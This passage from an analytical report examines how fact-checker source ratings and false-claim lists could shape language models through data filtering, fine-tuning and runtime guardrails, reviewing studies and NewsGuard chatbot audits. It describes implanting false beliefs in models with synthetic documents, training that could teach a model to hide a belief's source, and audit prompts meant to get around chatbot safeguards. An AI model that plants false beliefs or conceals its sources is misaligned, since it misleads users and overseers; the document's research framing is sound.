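The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of CulturaX. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model did. The other two sets also made answers more favorable, but less so. After 64,000 examples, the model trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country, while the one trained on CulturaX described it as an autocracy.

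The remaining studies compared commercial models' answers across languages. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to questions about China without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that were not about China. The pattern was similar when a language model judged answers to real users' questions. In a comparison of 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their own borders, models' answers were more favorable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free.

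This is good evidence that state media affects models. However, only the Llama experiment changed the training data, and a small amount of extra training on one kind of text is not much like building a commercial model. Waight and colleagues also measured favorability rather than accuracy. A flattering description of the National People's Congress may contain no checkable falsehood and so never appear on a false-claim list, but a source rating could still exclude the outlet that published it.

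### Copies on other sites

The same paper has the best evidence against relying on domains. Only 12% of the 3.1 million matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so blocking every such domain, including the honest ones, would remove only about 370,000 of them. One of the researchers told Princeton SPIA (2026) that the same phrasing moves through "newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages" until it looks like part of the background.

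The 12% figure comes from one language and an unusually powerful propaganda system. A domain list might do better against the Pravda network, which publishes on its own websites, as long as raters keep up with new ones and other sites do not copy the articles. Matching text instead of addresses, as Waight and colleagues did, would find more copies. It would also flag foreign newspapers that quote the propaganda to report on it.

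### State media in smaller languages

A dataset from October 2026 shows what a domain filter against state media would remove. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, took a database of state and public media, matched its outlets to 1,183 web addresses, and collected every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its multilingual counterpart. This yielded 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing articles that appeared in more than one crawl.

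The filter would remove very little English text. State media of all kinds, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in each crawl. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets told crawlers not to collect their pages, which reduced the number of those pages several-fold. Filtering out the controlled outlets would not restore the missing independent reporting.

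Filtering by source removes a far larger share of the text in languages with little text online. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Controlled outlets account for a little under 60% of these, so excluding them would remove about 10% of all Uyghur pages and 5% of Belarusian ones. Some of that text is propaganda, but some is weather, sport and ordinary prose from which a model could learn the language. There is more reason to filter propaganda in these languages because there is less other text to offset it, but filtering also leaves the model with less text to learn from.

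A single decision by a rater can also relabel a large amount of text. In 2025 the database's maintainers moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from "independent" to "controlled". Because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, this change relabeled about 9 million English pages, some more than a decade old. A developer who excluded "controlled" outlets would lose Voice of America articles from years when the database would have classed it as independent. Li and colleagues do not judge whether any outlet is accurate, and "controlled" does not mean false. Their list of controlled outlets also includes Al Jazeera.

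### What a model loses

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how filtering pretraining data by reliability ratings affects a model. To run one, researchers would train two models on equal amounts of text, excluding low-rated sites from one training set, and compare the models' factual recall and the falsehoods they repeat. The closest evidence comes from studies of filters for toxic and low-quality text.

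Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models on differently filtered data, each with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering out toxic text made the models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognizing it, even after fine-tuning on that task. The models that recognized it best were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the least toxic text rather than the most toxic. The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of the data, also lowered scores on unrelated question answering by 2.7% on average, though the smaller amount of text may explain that.

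A model trained without text from the Pravda network might similarly be worse at recognizing a Pravda story. The comparison is imperfect, because a toxicity filter removes toxic language wherever it occurs, while a source filter keeps news reports and fact checks that describe a hoax. A model could learn about the Merz story from those, but it would have less information about hoaxes that reliable outlets never covered.

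Longpre and colleagues also tried leaving out whole types of source. Question-answering scores fell by 2.7% without books, which were 7% of the data, and by 4.8% without the web crawl, which was 27%. Removing the web crawl also lowered scores on academic questions. Leaving out social media or academic papers made almost no difference on average. But scores rose by 2.5% when the researchers dropped the 9% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest in quality. These categories are much broader than a list of unreliable news sites, so the figures do not predict how much excluding those sites would lower scores.

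Maini and colleagues found a clearer case of a filter backfiring. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often each complied with harmful requests after some harmless extra training in mathematics. The model trained on only the safest documents complied 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on the full data. Rewriting unsafe documents to explain the dangers, instead of deleting them, lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and tagging unsafe text lowered it further. The study tested harmful requests rather than false news, but an article that explains why a rumor is wrong resembles these rewritten documents, and it may teach a model more than leaving the rumor out would.

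Filters meant to remove the same thing also disagree. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them on samples of Common Crawl. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. One list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, partly because it was aimed at pornography. A quality filter modeled on Wikipedia discarded about 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of the toxic ones. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argued that treating any collection of text as the standard of quality "entails a language ideology". A reliability rating has a clearer standard than resemblance to Wikipedia, but it too favors certain sources, namely publishers that look like conventional newsrooms, with named authors and a corrections page.

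*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) is the most recent challenge to filtering, and it applies to all filters. The researchers trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models of 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Large models even benefited from documents with shuffled words. The researchers projected that training on the full crawl would overtake training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

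If that holds, filtering for quality may one day be pointless. But Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether their answers are true, and they expect false statements to be an exception. A model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads that claim often enough. They argued that such text is rare, citing a brief search that found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answers to exam questions as refuting them. Their questions came from subjects such as astronomy and genetics, and their crawl ended before 2023. For a new hoax the ratio can be reversed, with thousands of Pravda articles repeating it and perhaps only a handful of articles debunking it.

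## What does a model learn from claims labelled false?

When the web has few debunks of a new hoax, a developer can supply them by fine-tuning the model on a rater's list of false claims. The way the developer turns each listing into training examples affects how well the model learns the rater's verdicts and what else it learns.

### From listing to training example

NewsGuard's listing about Friedrich Merz and the drones could become a training example in several forms:

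- **A claim with a correction.** The prompt asks whether Merz staged the drone incidents, and the answer is a short version of the debunk. Training raises the probability of each word of the answer, given the words before it.
- **A preferred and a rejected answer.** One answer corrects the story and the other affirms it. Training widens the gap between their scores, either in the model itself or in a reward model.
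- **A true/false label.** The model reads the claim and gives a probability that it is false, which training compares with the rater's verdict.

True/false labels are the easiest to analyze, because the answer is a single number.

### What the labels train a model to predict

Developers usually train on labels with log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the correct label. If the model gives "false" a probability of p, the loss is −log p when the label is "false" and −log(1 − p) when it is "true". Suppose that, among claims the model cannot tell apart, the rater labels a share q false. The average loss is then

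L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of this function is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The best prediction is therefore the probability that the rater labels the claim false.

The probability that the claim is false, t, may be quite different. If the rater labels a share s of false claims as false, and also a share f of true ones, then

q = s·t + f·(1 − t).

A rater makes q equal t at every value of t only if s is 1 and f is 0, meaning it never misses a false claim and never labels a true one false. If the rater makes mistakes, q can equal t only where those mistakes cancel out.

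The invented state news agency and newspaper from the discussion of refutability show how large the gap can be. A fifth of the agency's claims were false, but outsiders could refute only one in 20 of those, so q = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Only 4% of the newspaper's claims were false, but outsiders could refute three quarters of those, so q = 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to give the agency's claims a 1% chance of being false, when the true figure is 20%, and the newspaper's a 3% chance, when the true figure is 4%. More data of the same kind would not correct these estimates, because it would only improve the model's estimate of q.

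Every claim on the list is labelled "false", so its target is always 1. If p is the probability the model assigns to "false", the loss is about 0.36 at p = 0.7, 0.03 at p = 0.97, and zero only at p = 1. The target is the same whether the rater had a signed confession or good circumstantial evidence. Claims listed by mistake get the same label as those listed correctly, so the model can't learn the rater's error rate from these labels.

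The developer also has to decide how many true claims to include. If there are none, a model can bring its loss to zero by calling everything false. If half the training claims are true, the model learns probabilities suited to a setting where half of all claims are false. Suppose it gives a new claim an 80% chance of being false, which means the claim's features favor "false" by 4 to 1. If only 5% of the claims users ask about are false, the odds that this one is false should be 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.

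Training on corrections or preferred answers doesn't teach a model how strong the evidence against a claim was, unless the developer includes that in the answers or trains the model on confidence directly. Log loss on a correction trains the model to write what the correction's author would write, and a comparison that always favors the same answer keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores.

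### An experiment with 1,611 false claims

In the position paper *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025, revised 2026), Raza, Qureshi and colleagues tested training on false claims paired with corrections. They call the method "model immunization", by analogy with vaccines that expose the body to a weakened pathogen. They argue that training on human preferences gives only a diluted signal about truth, because graders also reward helpfulness, harmlessness and style. They therefore want models to see falsehoods explicitly labelled as false.

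The researchers collected 1,611 false claims: political claims from LIAR (a dataset of PolitiFact verdicts), health claims from Health Feedback, and science claims from Snopes and the news agency AFP. They paired each claim with a correction based on the fact-checkers' work, so the experiment delegated the definition of falsehood, though only for research. They mixed these pairs with 30,609 questions and answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. The false claims made up 5% of the examples.

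They fine-tuned four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the share of 200 held-out false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Both scores improved in all four models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only half a point.

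Raza and colleagues also varied the share of false claims in the training data for one of the models, Mistral-7B:

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

They recommend 5% to 10%, because larger percentages added little and reduced general ability more. At 20%, the MMLU score was 3.2 points below the original model's.

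The first row is the original model, not one fine-tuned on SQuAD alone, so some of the improvement could come from the 30,609 ordinary examples. But the steady rise from 2% to 10% suggests that the false claims caused most of the improvement.

In another experiment, the researchers trained only on health claims. The resulting model rejected 84.2% of held-out false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They did not report how often the original model rejected claims in each field. If it was near the 45.8% average, much of the training's effect carried over to science and politics. The model may have become better at spotting falsehoods, or just readier to reject claims.

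### Were the models also tested on true claims?

They were not: all 200 held-out claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. To measure discernment, researchers also need to know how often a model accepts true claims. In this example, the rejection rates for false claims are close to the reported averages, and the figures for true claims are invented:

| | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Average |
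|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 90% | 68% |
| After training | 76% | 45% | 60.5% |

After training on claims labelled false, a model could reject many more false claims and yet be worse at telling true from false. The published results do not rule this out.

Every claim in the fact-checked part of the training mixture was false, and the rest consisted of reading-comprehension questions. A model could have fitted that data by learning to reject anything that looks like a contested claim. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they leave the problem to future work. The stable MMLU scores are only weak evidence against this risk, because choosing among four exam answers is unlike judging a rumor. A better test would check whether the model accepts true claims, and it would be easy to build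 because Snopes rates more than a quarter of the claims it checks true or mostly true.

Raza and colleagues wanted the models to learn patterns as well as specific false claims. They argue that misinformation has recognizable features, such as invented citations, emotional language, false premises in questions, and hedges like "some experts believe". A model that has learned these features may catch a hoax that no rater has listed yet. But it may also reject a true report that uses such a hedge, or accept a false claim written in sober prose. The patterns could also be political if most of the listed claims come from one side.

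### Who decided the answers in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) might seem to provide a check on this, because it rewards true answers and not just rejection. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, are meant to draw out "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

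The three researchers also wrote the reference answers and backed each with a source such as a Wikipedia page. They counted a statement as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within astrology counted as false. TruthfulQA is rather like a false-claim list with three raters. To check their judgment, the three gave an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. Another researcher answered 250 questions using the internet, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. They suspect that some of the disagreement came from the outsiders' own mistakes.

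That is a low rate of disagreement, but most of the questions concern old, well-documented misconceptions. A model that gets better at answering them will not necessarily get better at judging last week's news story about drones.

A very cautious model can also score well without knowing the truth, because "No comment" counts as truthful when models write their own answers. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately, and the best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time. There is also a multiple-choice version, and Raza and colleagues do not specify which they used.

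The multiple-choice version has a different weakness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without access to the questions, and TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new multiple-choice format. *Judging by the Cover*, a September 2026 audit of the two-choice version, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. A classifier using only six style features, such as length, hedging and negation, picked out the true answers 68.9% of the time.

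Training a model to reject claims probably biases it toward answers that begin with "No". If Raza and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, that bias could account for some of the 12.4 points. True answers in TruthfulQA hedge slightly more than false ones, but the vaccine paper treats some kinds of hedging as a mark of misinformation, so a model can't rely on hedging as the same signal in both.

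The audit also tested what models learn from such labels. The researchers trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tried them on questions where the false answers had the style of true ones. One based on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Training it on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised this to 45.0%. The labels in the original set were almost all correct, but the classifier had learned mainly the style of true answers.

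### How deeply models hold what they learn

Even a model that has learned the right verdict may repeat it without using it elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the model fine-tuned on the Merz debunk. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens with different training methods. They used false facts so a model could not pass by relying on what it already knew.

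The researchers chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some were invented versions of recent events, some were technical errors that sound right, and some were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on those documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually one fact at a time. For comparison, they put facts in the model's prompt or edited the weights that stored a particular association.

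Training on documents worked best. A model trained to treat 450°F instead of 350°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes used the wrong temperature in software it wrote for a smart oven. It also accounted for the higher heat when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs.

The false beliefs also survived challenges. Telling the model that it had just learned something false, and should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its belief. In four-turn debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, the trained model usually held its position and often argued back, while models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B, which changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

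Training instilled blatant falsehoods much less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the trained-in facts as true. A stricter probe picked out most of the false ones but missed the most plausible: all the invented events dated after the model's training data ends, and three of the five dated before.

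False-claim lists are mostly plausible stories about recent events, so the technique should work well for teaching a model a rater's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The model would then keep asserting those mistakes when a user correctly disputed them.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model did just as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A developer that trains a model on a thousand rewordings of the question about Merz could easily produce one that answers it correctly but doesn't use that answer when responding to other questions.

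The number of documents also matters. Models usually came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, whereas Raza and colleagues used one correction per claim. Their models probably learned a way of responding to claims more than they learned 1,611 separate facts. A developer could afford to use far more documents, because 40,000 cost about $80 to generate. Generating that many for each of the roughly 500 state-sponsored narratives in NewsGuard's March 2025 database would cost about $40,000, not counting training.

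As a side effect, a model may bring up what it has learned when nobody asked about it. A model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS sometimes mentioned the drug in answers on other medical topics. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this problem, as did putting a marker at the top of each training document so that the model learned to associate the story with it.

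### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues report their most relevant result for false-claim lists in an appendix. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false details. These warnings weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. Even attributing the document to "Makebelievistan" did not help. When asked directly, the models easily recognized that the documents were false, but they still learned the contents.

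Only one method prevented this for every type of fact. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose instructions said the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

A model trained on the article snippets in NewsGuard's listings might learn the claims in them, even if they appeared under a heading such as "NewsGuard judges this false". Raza and colleagues warn that without clear labels "immunization becomes poison", and the appendix suggests that even clear labels may not be enough. A debunk is less risky because it argues against the claim throughout, rather than repeating it for 500 words under a one-line notice.

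A developer can also calculate the loss only on the correction, so that training never rewards the model for producing the claim. In a related test with conversations, Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts less effectively when they trained the model only on the assistant's words than when they also trained it on the user's.

In another appendix, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or missing, and this made no difference to how well the model learned the fact. That is discouraging for the 2023 proposal to fine-tune models on NewsGuard's source ratings. However, all the documents about a fact agreed, so the experiment didn't test what a model learns when a reputable source contradicts a dubious one. They cite earlier research suggesting that models can learn to rely more on sources that look reliable.

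### Facts supplied in a prompt

Models hold a fact from a prompt less firmly than one they were trained on. Sutradhar and Roger tried to close that gap in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), so that safety researchers could test how models behave under false beliefs without fine-tuning a new model for every fact.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and put a false fact in a marked slot in the model's instructions. The original model sometimes answered as if the fact were true, but it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. The researchers counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the slot, so the original model's belief rate on simple questions was 9%. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about many other false facts, with each document preceded by the slot containing its fact. The belief rate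 for facts the model wasn't trained on rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

On questions requiring indirect reasoning, this model came close to models trained on each fact separately. But it abandoned its answers more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references contradicted it. It also did worse on events after the end of its training data, because it had no information about them and so accepted the prompt's claims. A list of current hoaxes mostly covers such events.

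A developer with a licensed list might not want this kind of belief anyway. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it named the prompt as its source, but a user who learns that a verdict comes from NewsGuard can look up the listing or discount the verdict. They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot, but they caution that this might teach it to hide the source without changing what it believes. They regard the whole method as a tool for research, not for deployed models.

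Models trained on one fact at a time also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a fictional river. The model that was given its facts in the prompt kept most of this ability.

### Damage to other facts

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) showed this in tests where models answered from memory. The models learned new facts slowly, and as they learned them, they made more errors about facts they had known before, roughly in proportion to the number learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm but left many of the new facts unlearned.

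In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and traced its cause. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, such as the capitals of places and the languages of books. The model's accuracy on other facts it had already known reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When they trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

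New facts interfere with old ones that resemble them. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers gave the invented places random codes for names, even a million new facts did almost no damage. Lists of false claims could cause this kind of interference because they name many real politicians, countries and companies that resemble others the model already knows.

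Kaplan and colleagues found a good remedy in self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on familiar facts and froze a copy of it. As training continued on all the facts, they minimized

L = L_task + λ·L_distill,

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the training answers, L_distill measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the weight of that second term. The loss of accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Updating only the model's attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones. That would suit a developer that wants to teach a model how to respond to dubious claims without teaching it particular verdicts.

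Simpler remedies have had mixed results. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a few familiar facts late in training reduced the errors. But in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented models from quickly losing existing knowledge.

A broad exam such as MMLU could easily miss these errors, because they occur mainly in facts closely related to the new ones. After fine-tuning a model on debunks about Merz and the drones, a developer would need to ask it about other German politicians and other airport closures, including real drone incidents.

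## What changes when the list is applied while the model answers?

Applying a list at runtime doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to the model's knowledge of other facts. Source ratings can limit which web pages the model reads, and a false-claim list can trigger a check on the question or the draft answer.

### Excluding low-rated sites from search

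A chatbot with web access turns a question about the news into search queries and retrieves pages. A source filter removes pages from low-rated sites, much as a pretraining filter removes training text, and the model writes its answer from the remaining pages.

NewsGuard AI, the chatbot that NewsGuard launched in June 2026, applies the list while it answers. NewsGuard excludes sources that score below 60, promote provably false claims, or belong to foreign adversaries. The rule on false claims matters because a site can publish them and still score well above 60.

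The filter can't stop a false story that well-rated outlets publish. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a claim spread that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The flight histories showed no such trip. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, one of NewsGuard's monthly audits, Talbot and Olson (2025) found the story in the Telegraph, which NewsGuard scored at 75, and on the Australian site News.com.au, which had a perfect 100. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it as fact. A chatbot limited to sites scoring above 60 could have read both articles.

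A model that blocks known propaganda sites can still repeat their claims from other sites. Sadeghi (2025), who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, reports in *AI and Data Voids* that some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network by May 2025 but repeated Russian false claims from other unreliable sites. A list of approved sites would keep out new propaganda sites, but also honest sites that nobody has rated. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) found that AI systems already concentrate their citations on few outlets, with citations 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as web traffic. An approved list would probably increase that concentration, although Carragher did not test one.

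A chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on which pages it uses. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC stories. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find a relevant page and 32.7% from using a related page with different facts. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always extracted the right answer. A filter could prevent many errors by removing bad pages, but could also cause some by removing the only page with the answer.

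### Matching a question to a listed claim

A guardrail that uses a false-claim list typically works in four steps:

1. The software compares the user's question with the listed claims. A common method converts each text into an embedding, a long row of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. If the question is close enough to a listing, the software adds the listing and its debunk to the model's prompt.
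3. The model writes a draft with the debunk in front of it.
4. The software compares the draft with the list too. If it finds a new match, it supplies that debunk and the model writes the answer again.

The last step catches hoaxes that the user did not mention. For example, someone might ask why Germany is spending more on air defense, and the draft might include the false story that Friedrich Merz staged the drone incidents. This step makes the answer slower.

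A persistent user might talk the model out of a debunk that is only in its prompt. This often happened with prompted claims in Slocum and colleagues' debates, but those claims were false, so a correct debunk may hold up better.

### Missed and mistaken matches

The developer has to choose how similar a question must be to count as a match. If the threshold is too high, the software will miss paraphrases such as "Is the airport scare just a sales pitch for the arms budget?", which restates the Merz claim without mentioning Merz, drones or staging.

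If the threshold is too low, the software will catch true claims. "Did Merz cite the drone incidents when asking for more military spending?" shares most of its words with the listing but is about something else, and the answer could well be yes. A listing can also become outdated. Suppose police later charged an arms company's employee with flying a drone near an airport. A question about the charge would resemble the listing, and the model would receive a debunk written before the charge unless the rater had updated it.

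Even if the software rarely makes a mistaken match, many of its matches can be wrong, because most questions have nothing to do with listed claims. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a listed claim, and the software catches 95% of those but also wrongly matches 0.5% of all other questions. Out of a million questions, it would make 950 correct matches and 4,995 mistaken ones, so 84% of its matches would be wrong. If it wrongly matched only 0.05% of the other questions, about a third of its matches would still be wrong.

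Many of these mistakes would do no harm, because a model can ignore a debunk that is obviously irrelevant. A debunk of a similar but different claim is more dangerous. A developer could reduce these mismatches by having a second model check whether the question and the listing make the same claim.

### NewsGuard's test of its own guardrails

The Merz example comes from a test that NewsGuard reported in December 2025. Its analysts wrote 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations and gave them to ten leading chatbots and to their own system, which combined a commercial model with both filters. The ten chatbots repeated the false claims in about 60 of 300 answers (20%). The guarded system never repeated them, and either debunked the claim or answered that reliable sources did not support it. The analysts also asked for an article promoting a Russian false claim for the Pravda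 network to publish. Several chatbots wrote convincing articles, while the guarded system declined and debunked the claim.

The difference is too large to be luck. A system that repeated false claims 20% of the time would get through 30 independent prompts without a failure only about once in 800 attempts (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012). But a perfect score on 30 prompts does not mean the failure rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate r at which 30 successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

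(1 − r)³⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. That upper bound would be higher if the prompts were not independent. NewsGuard's regular audits use three prompts for each of ten claims. If this test did the same, and the three prompts about a claim always succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten independent trials and the bound would be about 26%.

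The design is a bigger problem than the sample size. NewsGuard chose the claims, wrote the debunks and graded the answers. Brill's remark that the system replaced false articles with the debunk implies that the claims were on NewsGuard's list, so the model had the debunks in its prompt when it answered. The test shows that the software matched the questions to listed claims and that the model used the debunks, but it is not evidence about hoaxes that NewsGuard has not yet listed.

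NewsGuard also did not report testing any true claims as controls, so a system that replied "Reliable sources do not support that" to every question would have had the same perfect score. The comparison was with other companies' chatbots rather than with the same model without the filter, so some of the difference may come from the model itself.

A better test would run the same model with neither filter, with each filter alone, and with both. It would include listed claims, false claims not on the list, and true claims that resemble listed ones. Outside graders would score the answers without knowing which version produced them.

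### NewsGuard's regular audits of chatbots

NewsGuard has audited the leading chatbots regularly since July 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten claims from the false-claim list and write three prompts for each:

- An "innocent user" asks neutrally about the claim.
- A "leading prompt" assumes that the claim is true and asks for more details.
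- A "malign actor" tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

Analysts count each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This is the newest overall rate on NewsGuard's public pages. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but its public summary of that audit gives no rate.

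The best-known figure is older. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rise from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to an extract from NewsGuard in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Since every answer falls into one of three categories, the share of debunks follows by subtraction for those two months:

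| Audit | Misinformation | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots both debunked and repeated more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts both misinformation and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributed the change to developers making chatbots decline less often and giving them web access. Whether chatbots improved overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

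The rates also jump from month to month. The rise from July to August was almost as large as the rise over the whole year (the July figure comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). Each audit uses only ten claims, so one that every chatbot repeats can add ten percentage points. Results for single chatbots are even less certain because each chatbot is tested on only 30 prompts. In August 2025 they ranged from 10% for Claude, or three answers, to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Euronews, 2025).

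The overall rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get false answers, because a third of the prompts come from someone trying to produce propaganda. If a chatbot repeated false claims for 10% of innocent prompts, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malign ones (invented figures), its overall rate would be 35%. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mixture as "a feature, not a bug", because some chatbot users do have an agenda or want to mass-produce falsehoods. That is a good reason to test all three types, but the results would be more useful if reported separately.

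In other, narrower audits in 2026, NewsGuard found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when analysts wrote as typical users, and that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time. A September audit looked at sources instead of claims. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited a partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Source ratings would be well suited to that problem.

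In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question about each. The test left out malign prompts. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories and failed less often than ordinary search results did. NPR graded the answers itself, which is an improvement, but it used NewsGuard's fact checks as the answer key. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare.

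NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells data meant to fix the problem and now has a chatbot competing with the ones it audits. When NewsGuard (2026) launched that chatbot, it said its audits since 2023 had found that leading models spread false claims 35% of the time. But 35% is the August 2025 figure, and the rates for June 2025, July 2025 and January 2026 were all lower.

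### Manipulation or missing information?

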